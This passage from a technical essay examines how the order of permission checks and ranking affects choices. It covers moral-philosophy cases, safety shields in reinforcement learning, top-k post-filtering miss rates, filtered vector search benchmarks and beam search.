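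The inference looks worse in another of Pummer's examples, in which someone can murder brutally, murder gently or not murder. Anyone who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently. If a program drops not murdering because of its low utility and then permits the least harmful option left, it permits a gentle murder.

### Two maximizers in a row

The least-harm rule behaves differently from a check such as "price under $15" because it is a maximizer, meaning it picks whatever is best by one measure. Filter-then-rank therefore applies two maximizers, first lowest harm and then highest utility. Cutting the menu to the top option and checking afterwards applies them in the opposite order.

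Chomicki shows with two employees that the order can matter. One joined in 1975 and earns 100,000, and the other joined in 1980 and earns 150,000. Selecting by length of service first leaves only the employee who joined in 1975, so selecting by highest salary afterwards returns the same person. Selecting by salary first leaves the employee who joined in 1980.

When neither measure has ties, the one applied first determines the choice. Two strict rankings therefore give the same result in both orders on every menu only if they are identical, since any two options they rank differently form a menu on which the results differ. When a least-harm rule is applied first, utility affects the choice only if several options share the lowest harm, for instance because the rule sorts harm into a few broad grades.

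Chomicki also proves that the order doesn't matter if both preferences are partial orders and the second contains the first, meaning that it ranks one option above another whenever the first does. Applying both in either order then gives the same result as applying the second alone. For example, the first could be "higher salary" and the second "higher salary, or longer service if salaries are equal". This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A preference that compares only books and one that compares only films can be applied in either order to a mixed menu, although neither contains the other.

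Both preferences must also be partial orders. In another of Chomicki's examples, the first preference puts a above b, and the second contains the first but also puts b above a. If the second preference is applied first, it removes both options. If the first is applied first, it removes only b, and a then survives the second because no remaining option is above it.

Economists have studied people who always apply two preferences in the same order. *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Maximization* (Horan, 2012) describes the best-known model, which Manzini and Mariotti published in 2007. The chooser has two *rationales*, each ranking some options above others. The chooser uses the first to remove every option that ranks below another option on the menu, then uses the second to pick the best of the rest.

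Horton's reluctant rescuer fits this model. The first rationale contains only one comparison, which ranks saving two above saving one. The second is the rescuer's own ranking, which puts saving one first, doing nothing second and saving two last.

| Menu | Permitted | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| one, two | two | two |
| nothing, one | nothing, one | one |
| nothing, two | nothing, two | nothing |
| nothing, one, two | nothing, two | nothing |

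The rescuer chooses saving two over saving one, saving one over doing nothing, and doing nothing over saving two. No fixed utilities can produce this cycle. A designer therefore can't replace the check with a fixed penalty on saving one, because the penalty would have to apply only when saving two is possible.

The last row is also uncomfortable, because the rescuer stops saving the first child once it becomes possible to save a second. Filter-then-rank has worked correctly, but it gives the result that Horton found implausible, that you ought to save neither child rather than only one. Anyone who rejects that result has to change the permission rule, because reordering the steps doesn't address the moral problem. Horton proposes that if you are willing to save one child, you ought to save both. With all three options available, the rescuer may then neither do nothing nor save only one, so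 they save both. Pummer objects that this asks less of people who are unwilling to help. Under Horton's rule, someone who was willing to give up their arms but keeps them has done wrong, while someone who was never willing has not.

The polite guest doesn't fit the two-rationale model. Manzini and Mariotti proved that choices fit it exactly when they satisfy two conditions. One, called Expansion, requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen from the two combined. The other requires that if x is chosen from {x, y} and from a larger menu containing both, y is never chosen from a menu in between. The guest takes the small slice from {small, medium} and from {small, large}, but the medium slice from all three, which violates Expansion. Horan mentions politeness as a possible source of one of the rationales, but no pair of rationales can reproduce this form of it.

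### Which menu the check has to use

When an option's permission depends on the other options, every option should be judged against the same fixed menu. In the cases above, that menu is the set of options available before any ranking or truncation. The program should work out each verdict on this menu and store it so that it doesn't change later. If the scores and the way ties are broken are also fixed, filter-then-rank and the full scan select the same action.

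The least-harm rule needs one pass through the menu to find the lowest harm, and the scan can then compare each option's harm with that number as it goes down the ranking. Because the pass has to cover every option, including those that rank far below the eventual choice, ranking first loses much of its advantage when harm is slow to assess. One less harmful option is enough to reject an option, but accepting it requires checking all the others. More generally, if a rule satisfies contraction consistency, any option it forbids on a shortened menu is also forbidden on the full menu, but an option it permits on the shortened menu may be forbidden on the full one.

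Removing forbidden options is safer than removing low-ranked ones. Horan notes that a filter based on a transitive rationale has the strong superset property, which means that deleting options it forbids doesn't change which of the others it permits. On a finite menu, every forbidden option loses to some permitted one, so by transitivity anything that lost to a forbidden option also loses to a permitted option that remains. Under the least-harm rule or in Horton's case, a scan can therefore delete the options it rejects and check the rest against what remains. It can't do this under the cake rule, because deleting the large slice changes whether the medium one is permitted.

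When several rules apply, we also have to decide whether an option that one rule forbids still counts when we apply another. Suppose a third option, v, causes no harm but is illegal. If v counts, the least-harm rule forbids x and y, the law forbids v, and no option remains. It makes more sense to remove v first and then find the least harmful of the lawful options.

The cake rule needs the opposite treatment. If the large slice contains nuts and the guest is allergic to them, removing that slice first would make the medium slice the largest on the list and leave the guest with the small one. But the rule exists so that others can have the largest slice, and they can still eat this one, so it should count even though the guest may not take it.

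## What if later permissions change the value of an action now?

The disk buyer, the polite guest and the reluctant rescuer each choose once, but a robot chooses repeatedly, and the value of its first action depends on what it does next. If the robot scores that action by assuming it will later take a forbidden one, it can do badly even though it checks that each action is permitted before taking it.

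Suppose an agent first goes left (L) or right (R), and both moves are permitted. After L, it can choose between a forbidden option worth 10 and a permitted option worth 1. After R, its only option is a permitted one worth 5.

| First move | Options that follow | Score if every later option counts | Score if only permitted options count |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 (forbidden), 1 (permitted) | 10 | 1 |
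| R | 5 (permitted) | 5 | 5 |

An agent that ignores later permissions gives L a score of 10 and takes it. At the second step, the check rejects the option worth 10, so the agent gets 1. An agent that counts only permitted options takes R and gets 5.

Changing the order of checking and ranking doesn't help the first agent. Both moves are permitted at the first step, so filter-then-rank removes nothing and picks L, the worse move. The full scan also picks L, since the two orders agree at every step, as the proof for the full scan shows.

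Dargasz describes a delivery robot that must not push people off a narrow bridge. It would have this problem if it could also take a longer route around. A score calculated as if the robot could push through the crowd is higher for the bridge, but once there, the robot isn't allowed to push anyone and has to wait.

The problem disappears if the agent chooses a whole plan at once. The menu then contains three plans: L then 10, L then 1, and R then 5. The first is forbidden because it contains a forbidden step, and both orders select the third. But the number of plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With eight actions at each of ten steps, there are more than a billion plans. Agents therefore usually score one action at a time, and those scores have to account for later permissions.

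### Two ways to compute the scores

Let s be the current state, A(s) the actions available in it, and P(s) the permitted actions among them. Action a brings an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to the next state, s′. Both recursions below start at the end of the task, where an action's score is just its reward, and work backwards.

| Recursion | Score of action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max Q(s′, b) over all b in A(s′) |
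| Constrained | C(s, a) = r(s, a) + max C(s′, b) over all b in P(s′) |

The two recursions differ only in which next actions they maximize over. For L, the unconstrained recursion takes the larger of 10 and 1, while the constrained one can take only the 1. If chance affects the next state, both recursions average the second term over the possible next states. For tasks with no fixed end, they also multiply that term by a discount factor slightly below 1.

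An agent that always takes the permitted action with the highest C gets the best result possible with permitted actions. An agent that takes the permitted action with the highest Q does equally well if and only if that action also has the highest C among permitted actions in every state the agent reaches. So the agent must rank actions on the assumption that only permitted actions will follow, or use a ranking that puts the same permitted action first.

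Sometimes an unconstrained ranking passes this test by luck. If the permitted option after L were worth 7 instead of 1, both recursions would favor L. Unlike in a single choice, the size of the gaps between the options' values matters here, as well as their order. The agent's loss can also be arbitrarily large, since the permitted option after L could be worth −1,000 or any lower number.

An agent can sometimes confirm a choice without computing C. Since P(s′) is part of A(s′), C is never higher than Q. Suppose the permitted first move with the highest Q begins a plan that reaches this score using only permitted actions. That move's C then equals its Q. Every other permitted move has a C no higher than its own Q, which is no higher than the first move's Q, so no permitted plan is better. In the example, "L then 10" fails this test, so the score of L may be too high.

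Designers often subtract a penalty for forbidden actions and keep the unconstrained recursion. In the example, any penalty above 5 makes R the better first move. In a longer task, the penalty needed depends on how much reward is at stake, and an agent that is still learning may estimate the scores badly. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* tested penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 in several simulated control tasks. Higher penalties made the agents safer but didn't guarantee safety.

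*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses the constrained recursion. Its agent updates each score by taking the maximum only over next actions that pass the check, so that infeasible actions do not inflate earlier scores. But its controller also keeps each command close to the previous one, and the update ignores this restriction. The scores can therefore still be too high where the best continuation needs a sudden change of command.

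### What a shield looks ahead for

A shield also has to account for later steps, since an action may be harmless now but make an accident unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that must stay below 100 liters. Whenever the controller opens or closes the inflow valve, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds. An open valve can add 2 liters per second while nothing flows out, so opening it can add 6 liters before the controller may close it again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 liters, because the level can reach 99 from 93 but 100 from 94.

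To find such limits, the software models the task as a game against the environment and computes the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. This also prevents dead ends, where no permitted action remains.

But the shield checks future steps only for safety. In the two-step example, it permits L because a permitted option remains afterwards, even though that option has a low value. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, most post-posed shields interrupt the agent only when it is about to take an unsafe action. Designers value this because it leaves the agent as much freedom as possible. In the example, however, the shield intervenes only when the agent tries to take the option worth 10, and by then R is no longer available.

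### Pre-shields, post-shields and ranked lists

Recent papers mostly call preemptive shields *pre-shields* and post-posed shields *post-shields*. The formal definitions still differ in a way that affects the choice.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, defines a pre-shield as a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns a set of allowed actions. The agent must be able to receive this set and choose from it. On the eight-option menu, where only d, f and g are permitted, such an agent picks d, as filter-then-rank does.

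Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, instead keep only the actions that the controller proposes and the shield allows. If the controller proposes only a and the shield excludes it, no action is left, as in choose-then-check. So a pre-shield amounts to filter-then-rank only if the agent ranks all the actions the shield allows.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues show how to build each kind of shield from the other. They build a pre-shield from a post-shield by collecting all the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. A post-shield built from a pre-shield keeps every choice the pre-shield allows and replaces the others. This requires a rule for choosing the replacement, which the pre-shield doesn't contain. They set the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and rescale the rest. If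 the agent gave no probability to any safe action, they pick a safe one at random.

Converting a post-shield into a pre-shield loses the replacement rule. In the eight-option menu, a post-shield that replaces every forbidden action with d and one that replaces it with g both produce the same pre-shield, which allows d, f and g. Cano Córdoba proves more generally that, for a given safety rule, at most one pre-shield is correct while interfering as little as possible, but several post-shields can meet that standard with different replacements. Cano and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of shield are the same for synthesis, meaning the computation of which actions are safe. They still differ for utility, because a post-shield also determines the replacement, and d is worth 7 while g is worth only 4.

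Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the agent give the shield a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The agent's ranking therefore determines which action replaces an unsafe one. With the same scores and tie-breaking, this method selects the same action as a pre-shield whenever the list is long enough to include the best safe action, at position r\*. If the list is shorter, the shield's fallback determines the action.

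A complete list is always long enough, and so is a list that leaves out only one action. The shield guarantees that at least one action is safe, so if every action on the shorter list is unsafe, the missing one must be safe, and the fallback can only pick that one.

Some agents already have what they need to rank every action. Q-learning, for example, is a common method that learns a score for each action in each state. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the agent's chosen action if it is allowed and otherwise uses these scores to find the best allowed one.

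### Shielding during training or only afterwards

Even with a complete list, the agent chooses L if it learned its scores without the shield. Training with the shield can correct this. With a pre-shield, the agent only ever gets 1 after L, never 10, so the score of L settles at 1.

With a post-shield, the agent may still try for 10, but the shield substitutes the permitted option and the agent receives 1. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest scoring the rejected action with either a punishment or the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases, the best score available after L becomes 1, and the agent learns to prefer R.

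This can go wrong if the agent updates only the action that the shield executed. If it previously learned that the forbidden option is worth 10, that score stays in its table, and a maximum over all actions keeps the score of L at 10. The agent must either update the rejected action too or leave it out of the maximum. The opposite mistake is to update only the rejected action, because the agent then learns nothing about the action that earned the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal.

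Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary tasks also converge under either kind of shield if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to see the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open. Second, if no action on the agent's list is safe, the shield must choose its fallback with probabilities that don't change over time. Otherwise the same list in the same state would have different consequences early and late in training.

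They also compared list lengths. A simulated robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two colored regions in order without hitting a wall or another robot circling the center. It could move in four directions, so a list of three was as good as a complete one. The robot found the optimal path only with a list of three and no penalties for unsafe proposals. With a list of one, or with penalties, it settled on a worse path.

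This is weak evidence that longer lists lead to better replacements. In principle, every version has the same best path, since the robot can always propose the right safe action itself. The difference must come from how well each version learned, and the longer list also let the robot learn more per step. After an unsafe proposal, the robot could update up to four actions with a list of three, but only two with a list of one.

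*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents trained under a shield with agents that received one only after training. Agents trained under the shield did better overall on tasks that included keeping a ball bouncing and following another car as closely as possible without crashing. The researchers averaged the results over ten repetitions of training and evaluation, with 1,000 simulated runs in each evaluation.

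For the car-following task, the study also tried different ways of replacing an unsafe action. Lower costs are better.

| When the shield was added | How it replaced unsafe actions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Random safe action | 11,371 |
| After training | Safe action chosen to minimize interventions | 11,791 |
| After training | Safe action chosen to minimize cost | 10,768 |
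| After training | Safe action the agent scored highest | 11,493 |
| Before training | No replacement needed | 6,912 |

The full scan down the agent's own ranking (fourth row) did slightly worse than picking a safe action at random. (The paper gives the change as −1.1%, but its listed costs give +1.1%.) Even replacements chosen to minimize cost reduced it by only 5.3%, while training under the shield reduced it by 39.2%. We would expect this if the main problem was the scores rather than the choice of replacement. The gap may also reflect easier learning, because an agent trained under the shield doesn't spend time exploring unsafe states. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

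Training under a shield has since become easier to set up. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) wraps the training environment and marks each action as safe or unsafe at every step. The software doesn't help with an agent that has already been trained.

### When the rule allows some risk

Shields like the one for the water tank forbid any action that could lead to an accident they can't prevent. Where some risk is unavoidable, a designer may instead cap the probability of ever reaching a bad state. Whether an action is permitted can then depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

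Heck and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a bad outcome may be at most 50%. The agent ends up in one of two states, each with probability 1/2. Both states offer a safe action and a risky one that always ends badly. A policy (a rule for what to do in each state) that chooses the risky action in only one state has a 50% chance of a bad outcome, which is allowed, but a policy that chooses it in both is certain to end badly.

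Suppose the agent reaches the first state and proposes the risky action. If it would have chosen the safe action in the second state, its policy is within the limit and the shield should not interfere. If it would have chosen the risky action there too, the shield has to block that action in at least one of the two states. But the shield checks only the state the agent is in, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

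Heck and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the limit on risk is zero, a single shield can make every policy safe without interfering with those that already are. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some tasks have no such shield. A common shortcut is to restrict how much risk each action may add, but this does not guarantee safety, since several small increases can together exceed the limit.

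The proof for the full scan requires each option to have a single verdict of its own. In these tasks, individual actions don't have one, but complete policies do, so the two orders still agree if the agent ranks and checks complete policies. To check actions one at a time, the designer must decide in advance where the agent may take risks, for instance only in the first state. This is safe, but it rules out the best permitted policy if the risky action is worth more in the second state.

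Heck and colleagues build shields of this kind from records of an agent's choices. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through the recorded choices and add each one if the shield would remain safe. The result depends heavily on the order, because adding a less useful choice early can leave too little allowable risk to add a better one later. Adding the most valuable choices first can help, but it doesn't guarantee the best combination, since one valuable choice may use as much of the allowable risk as two others that are worth more together.

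## How often does checking only the top k options miss the best permitted one?

A top-k check examines only the k highest-ranked options, as when an agent gives a shield a ranked list. If scores, verdicts and tie-breaking are fixed and the menu contains a permitted option, this check selects the same option as filter-then-rank if and only if k is at least r\*, the position of the best permitted option in the ranking.

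If k is smaller than r\*, every option the procedure checks is forbidden and it returns nothing. So with fixed verdicts, it returns either the best permitted option or nothing.

Finding r\* takes a full scan, so a designer who fixes k before checking doesn't know r\* and needs some idea of how it varies from menu to menu.

### When permission is unrelated to utility

Suppose m of the N options are permitted and permission has nothing to do with utility, so the permitted options are equally likely to occupy any m positions in the ranking. The top-k check misses when the first k positions hold only forbidden options. There are C(N, k) ways to pick k options from N, all equally likely to be the top k, and C(N − m, k) of them contain only forbidden options. The chance of a miss is therefore

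C(N − m, k) / C(N, k).

On the eight-option menu, with three permitted options and k = 3, this is 10/56, or about 18%.

The same probability is also a product of k factors. The first option is forbidden with probability (N − m)/N, which is 1 − p, where p is the pass rate. Given that the first is forbidden, the second is forbidden with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), which is slightly lower, and each later factor is lower still. So (1 − p)^k slightly overstates the risk, but it is a good approximation when k is small compared with N.

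If 50 of 1,000 options are permitted, checking only the top 20 has a 35.5% chance of missing the best permitted one by the exact formula, and 35.8% by the approximation. A 99% chance of finding it requires 86 checks by the exact formula and 90 by the approximation.

A full scan of this menu takes 19.6 checks on average. The m permitted options divide the ranking into m + 1 gaps: one above the best permitted option, one below the worst, and one between each neighboring pair. Each of the N − m forbidden options is equally likely to fall into any gap, so on average (N − m)/(m + 1) of them rank above the best permitted option. The scan checks those and then the best permitted option, for an average of (N + 1)/(m + 1) checks.

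Checking only the top 20 options often misses the best permitted one, even though the average scan is shorter than 20 checks. Half of all scans end within 14 checks, but a few run very long, and a top-20 check stops before those reach a permitted option. Setting k to the average scan length gives a miss rate of about 37% when the pass rate is low and the menu is large.

The table gives the figures for menus of 1,000 options.

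| Permitted options | Miss rate, k = 20 | Miss rate, k = 100 | k for 99% success | Average full scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.9% | under 0.1% | 43 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 35.5% | 0.4% | 86 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 81.6% | 34.7% | 368 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 98.0% | 90.0% | 990 | 500.5 |

The number of options hardly matters if the share permitted stays the same and k is small. With a million options and 5% permitted, checking only the top 20 still misses the best permitted option about 36% of the time.

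### When forbidden options crowd the top

These formulas can be badly wrong when permission depends on utility. Suppose the 100 highest-utility options on a menu of 1,000 are forbidden and the other 900 are permitted. The best permitted option is then at rank 101 (r\* = 101), so a top-100 check returns nothing, although 90% of the menu is permitted. Someone who knew only the pass rate and assumed independence would put the chance of this below 1 in 10^100.

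Dependence between permission and utility can also help. If only the 100 best of 1,000 options are permitted, k = 1 is enough, even though the pass rate is 10%.

The miss rate depends on what share of the options near the top of the ranking are permitted. Suppose 5% of a large menu is permitted overall. With k = 20, the check misses the best permitted option about 82% of the time if only 1% of the options near the top are permitted, and about 1% of the time if 20% are.

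Even that rate isn't enough to predict misses if verdicts are clustered in the ranking. Suppose the 1,000 options form 100 groups of ten near-duplicates, each group sits together in the ranking, and the rule permits five whole groups. The top 20 then contains only two groups, so we learn little more from checking all 20 options than from checking one in each group. The chance that both groups are forbidden is 90%, compared with a 35.5% chance that all 20 options are forbidden if verdicts are independent.

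There are two reasons to expect forbidden options near the top when a constraint matters. The first is a selection effect, because people notice a check when it changes the choice, which happens only when r\* is above 1. The second is that people usually forbid things that are attractive by the measure the chooser uses but bad by some other measure. If a courier firm ranks driving plans by speed, for example, many of the fastest plans break the speed limit.

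Price caps work similarly, because better products tend to cost more. Suppose a buyer ranks 1,000 laptops by quality and can afford 60% of them. If price rises strictly with quality, the 400 best are too expensive and r\* = 401. With 10,000 laptops, r\* would be 4,001. If price were unrelated to quality, the buyer would need about 1.7 checks on average in either case.

Some constraints leave many permitted options near the top of the ranking. Someone looking for Korean-language films similar to a Korean thriller, for example, will probably find many there. A designer can measure how far down the best permitted option falls by running full scans on a sample of past menus and recording its rank, r\*, for each. Setting k to the 99th percentile of those ranks would have missed the best permitted option in at most 1% of the sample, whatever the correlation between permission and utility, though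 new menus may differ from old ones.

### One option or a list

Search engines and databases usually return several results. To include the j best permitted options, k must be at least the rank of the jth permitted one. When permission is unrelated to utility, the gaps between permitted options all have the same average length, so this rank averages j(N + 1)/(m + 1). For ten results from the menu with 50 permitted options out of 1,000, the average is 196. Keeping the top 200 yields ten permitted options on average, but fewer than ten about 44% of the time.

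A list that is too short still starts with the right options and is missing only the last ones. Researchers measure such failures by *recall*, the share of the j best permitted options that the search returns.

A search can have low recall and still find the single best option almost every time. With pgvector's 40 candidates and a pass rate of 10%, a user who asks for ten results gets a recall of about 40%. But if the 40 candidates really are the closest and the condition is unrelated to closeness, the best permitted row is missing only 1.5% of the time (0.9^40). With a pass rate of 1%, recall drops to about 4% and the best row is missing 67% of the time. Recall for ten results therefore doesn't measure the chance of picking the wrong action.

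### What the vector-search benchmarks found

Researchers have measured this problem most in vector search, where they call the top-k check *post-filtering* and the pass rate "selectivity". Low selectivity means that few items pass.

Most of the tests use graph or partition indexes. A graph index, such as HNSW, links each item to others nearby, and the search follows these links towards the query. A partition index, such as IVFFlat, groups the items into clusters, and the search covers only the clusters nearest to the query.

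In *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026) tested pgvector, the search library FAISS and the vector database Milvus on descriptions of movies and user reviews. The collections ranged from about 10,000 to 2.6 million items. Each had 1,000 queries for the 1, 10, 40 or 100 closest items above some threshold, such as a minimum rating. Between 0.03% and 50% of the items passed the thresholds. The researchers treated the results of filter-then-rank with exact distances as the correct answers.

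Recall fell with both kinds of index as fewer items passed the filter, except in Milvus. Requesting more results without changing the search settings also lowered recall, because the pool of candidates didn't grow. This effect was especially strong for pgvector's graph index with post-filtering, except where recall jumped to 100% because PostgreSQL switched to a plan that filters first and computes exact distances. In one example, it post-filtered when 20 results were requested and filtered first when 21 were.

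Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, measured search speed at a required 90% recall for ten results. They used four datasets of up to 10 million items, with pass rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The graph index in FAISS, which they class as post-filtering, could not reach 90% recall at a pass rate of 0.1%, but it was competitive with specialized methods at a pass rate of 50%.

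In *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Shi, Cai and Zheng, 2025), the post-filtering programs search again with a larger k when too few results pass the filter. The study used six real datasets with up to five million items. When few items passed, post-filtering slowed down more sharply than the other methods.

The damage appears as lost recall or lost speed, depending on what the test holds fixed. *JAG* (2026) reports each method's recall while answering more than 5,000 queries per second. At that speed, the recall of all the general-purpose methods fell towards zero as the pass rate dropped. A method with near-zero recall in such a test can still find the right items if it has more time.

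### What correlation does to the results

Amanbayev and colleagues measure correlation by dividing the pass rate among a query's nearest neighbors by the pass rate in the whole collection. If this ratio is r, the score is (r − 1)/(r + 1). It is 0 when the two rates are equal, −1 when no neighbor passes, and close to 1 when the neighbors pass far more often than other items. If 5% of the collection passes, the score is −0.67 when 1% of the neighbors pass and 0.6 when 20% do.

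The average score over all queries was close to 0, but individual scores covered nearly the whole range. In every system, recall was lowest for queries scoring below −0.3 and highest for those scoring above 0.3. Some of this gap may not be due to correlation, because the lowest group may contain more queries with low pass rates. The researchers looked at 2,048 neighbors per query, and at a pass rate of 0.03%, fewer than one of them passes on average, so many queries score −1 by chance.

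Other studies set the correlation deliberately. *JAG* used images with keywords. Its condition required the group of keywords closest to the query image for positive correlation, and the farthest group for negative correlation. Post-filtering was extremely fast with positive correlation but performed poorly with other conditions of the same type.

In *VADER*, Chatzakis, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted how many vectors a search had to examine to reach 90% recall in one example. At a pass rate of 1%, changing only the correlation raised the number by a factor of up to 30. Without correlation, lowering the pass rate from 100% to 1% raised it by a factor of up to 8. The formula for an exact ranking predicts a factor of about 100 for this drop. The measured factor is probably smaller because an approximate search examines many vectors even without a condition. In this example, the pass rate alone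 was a poor guide to how many vectors the search had to examine.

*An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (2026) provides the clearest contrast between the two orders. At a pass rate of 1%, pgvector's iterative scan, which fetches more candidates when too few pass, was 89% slower under negative correlation than under positive correlation. ScaNN, a partition index that checks the condition before comparing distances, was 6% faster under negative correlation. We would expect this, since a method that removes the forbidden items first doesn't have to work through those that rank above the permitted ones.

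### Losses that come from the index

The formulas for the top-k check assume that the first k items are the k best, which an approximate index doesn't guarantee. Suppose a user wants ten results and eight of the ten best permitted items are among the 200 closest items. Post-filtering an exact list of 200 would lose the other two to truncation. If the index also misses one of the eight, recall falls to 70%. Raising k far enough recovers the two items lost to truncation, but may not recover the one the index missed.

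Recall against exact filter-then-rank combines the losses from truncation and from the approximate index. The returned results can partly separate the two. Truncating an exact ranking can leave too few results, but those that remain are still the best permitted items. So if a search returns an item outside the true top ten permitted items, the index must have missed a better one. If the search returns too few results, either cause is possible.

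A search index can miss permitted items even when permission is checked first. In tests by Amanbayev and colleagues, FAISS also lost recall, although it identified the permitted items before searching. Its graph search keeps a queue of limited length, and forbidden items take up places that permitted ones could fill. Milvus keeps two queues, one for permitted results and one for forbidden items, which it uses only to reach other items. With separate queues, its recall stayed near perfect when 5% to 10% of items were permitted.

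Li and colleagues call the FAISS graph index post-filtering, while Amanbayev and colleagues classify FAISS as pre-filtering. Either name is defensible because the software prepares the list of permitted items before the search but consults it during the search. The graph index's failure at a pass rate of 0.1% is therefore poor evidence about checking permission only after the search has finished. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the way a graph search narrows in on the query and stops exploring. A partition index in the same library reached the required recall on all datasets.

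Removing forbidden items too aggressively can make a graph search worse. The ACORN-1 method continues the search only through permitted items, looking up to two links away. *RACORN* (2026) compared it with an ordinary HNSW search on the same graphs, which held 1 million to 100 million vectors. The conditions let through a random share of the items, and each query asked for 100 results.

| Pass rate | ACORN-1 queries that returned fewer than 100 results |
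|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4–10.5% |
| 0.5% | 12.8–48% |
| 0.1% | all |

ACORN-1 ran out of permitted items to move to, although enough existed elsewhere in the collection. The ordinary search kept its recall, but its work grew roughly in proportion to 100 divided by the pass rate, which is also the average position of the 100th permitted item in a long ranking. The ordinary search would take around 10,000 steps at a pass rate of 1% and around 100,000 at 0.1%.

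*Compass* (2025) found a related loss even when many items were permitted. Two methods that compute distances only for permitted items, one of them ACORN, could not reliably reach 90% recall. A search that skips forbidden items can miss a permitted item that is close to the query but linked from a forbidden one.

Higher recall for ten results also doesn't show which cause of missed items matters when only one result is needed. In tests by Shi and colleagues, post-filtering with a compressed partition index had high recall for a single result but much lower recall for 100. They attribute the lower recall to the index, because the 100 closest permitted items lie in many clusters and the search visits only some of them.

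### Doubling k until enough options pass

If the pass rate p is known, a program that needs j results can ask for j/p candidates, of which j pass on average. But as the example with 200 candidates shows, fewer than j pass almost half the time, even without correlation. If only 1% of the items near the query pass instead of the expected 5%, about two of those 200 candidates pass instead of ten.

*Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Milvus that needs no estimate. Milvus first retrieves as many candidates as the user wants results. If too few pass the filter, it doubles the number of candidates and searches again, repeating until enough pass.

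If the ranking is exact and k has no limit, doubling k until the list contains at least j permitted options always gives the same result as filter-then-rank, because everything outside the list ranks below those options. If the menu has fewer than j permitted options, k grows until the list covers the whole menu. A correlation between utility and permission can delay the result without changing it. For example, if the 100 best options on a menu are forbidden, a program that starts with k = 1 succeeds at k = 128.

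Doubling the number of candidates repeats work if each search starts over. If the tenth permitted option is at position 196, the program retrieves lists of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and finally 320 candidates, 630 in total. The last list is always less than twice as long as necessary, and all the lists together are less than twice as long as the last one, so the total is less than four times the minimum. A program that can resume the previous search, as pgvector's iterative scan does, retrieves less than twice the minimum.

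Even so, the minimum may be large. For the laptop buyer, with r\* = 401, doubling from k = 1 continues to k = 512 and retrieves 1,023 candidates in total, more than the number of laptops in the shop. Many programs therefore set a limit. The post-filtering programs that Shi and colleagues tested stop when enough results pass or when they reach a maximum search size. With such a limit, doubling becomes a top-k check again, where k is the size of the largest list the program will retrieve, and it fails whenever r\* is larger than k.

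Doubling also doesn't correct an index that overlooks good items, because it counts the results that pass without checking whether they are the best. Chatzakis and colleagues make this objection to iterative scan, which stops as soon as it has enough results, even if it has missed closer permitted items. Their program, VADER, uses a trained model to estimate recall during the search and stops when the estimate reaches the user's target. It can continue past the first ten results that pass, but its estimate can be wrong, so it doesn't guarantee finding the best ones.

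Milvus now seems to work differently. According to Amanbayev and colleagues, version 2.6.6 determines which items are permitted before it searches. If more than 93% are forbidden, it ignores the index and compares the query with every permitted item, which typically takes 1 to 5 milliseconds per segment of data and finds all the correct results. It does the same if a graph search returns too few results. This second safeguard still only counts results, so it can't detect a full list that lacks the best permitted item.

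## Why can beam search lose the best permitted sequence?

A top-k check starts from a ranking of the whole menu. When the options are sentences or programs, nobody can compute that ranking. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce more than 10^225 sequences of 50 tokens. Search algorithms therefore build sequences one token at a time and discard most of them before they are complete. Discarding the beginning of a sequence also discards every sequence that starts that way, including any permitted ones with high utility.

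*Beam search* is a common way to do this. The utility of a sequence here is its probability under the model, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The search holds a fixed number of partial sequences, or *prefixes*, and this number is its *width*, w. At each step, it does three things:

1. It extends every prefix it holds by every possible next token.
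2. It multiplies the probability of each prefix by the probability of the new token.
3. It keeps the w most probable results and discards the rest.

Suppose every sequence has two tokens. The first is a, b or c, and the second is x or y. The rule permits x only after c, and y after anything.

| First token | Probability | Followed by x | Followed by y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 (forbidden) | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
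| b | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 (forbidden) | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

Filter-then-rank over all six sequences removes ax and bx and returns cx, which has a probability of 0.16. A beam search of width 2 keeps a and b at the first step and drops c, so it can no longer return cx. It then extends a and b to ax, bx, by and ay. If it keeps the top two, ax and bx, and checks them afterwards, both fail and it returns nothing. If it removes forbidden sequences before each cut, it returns the sequence by, which has a probability of 0.06.

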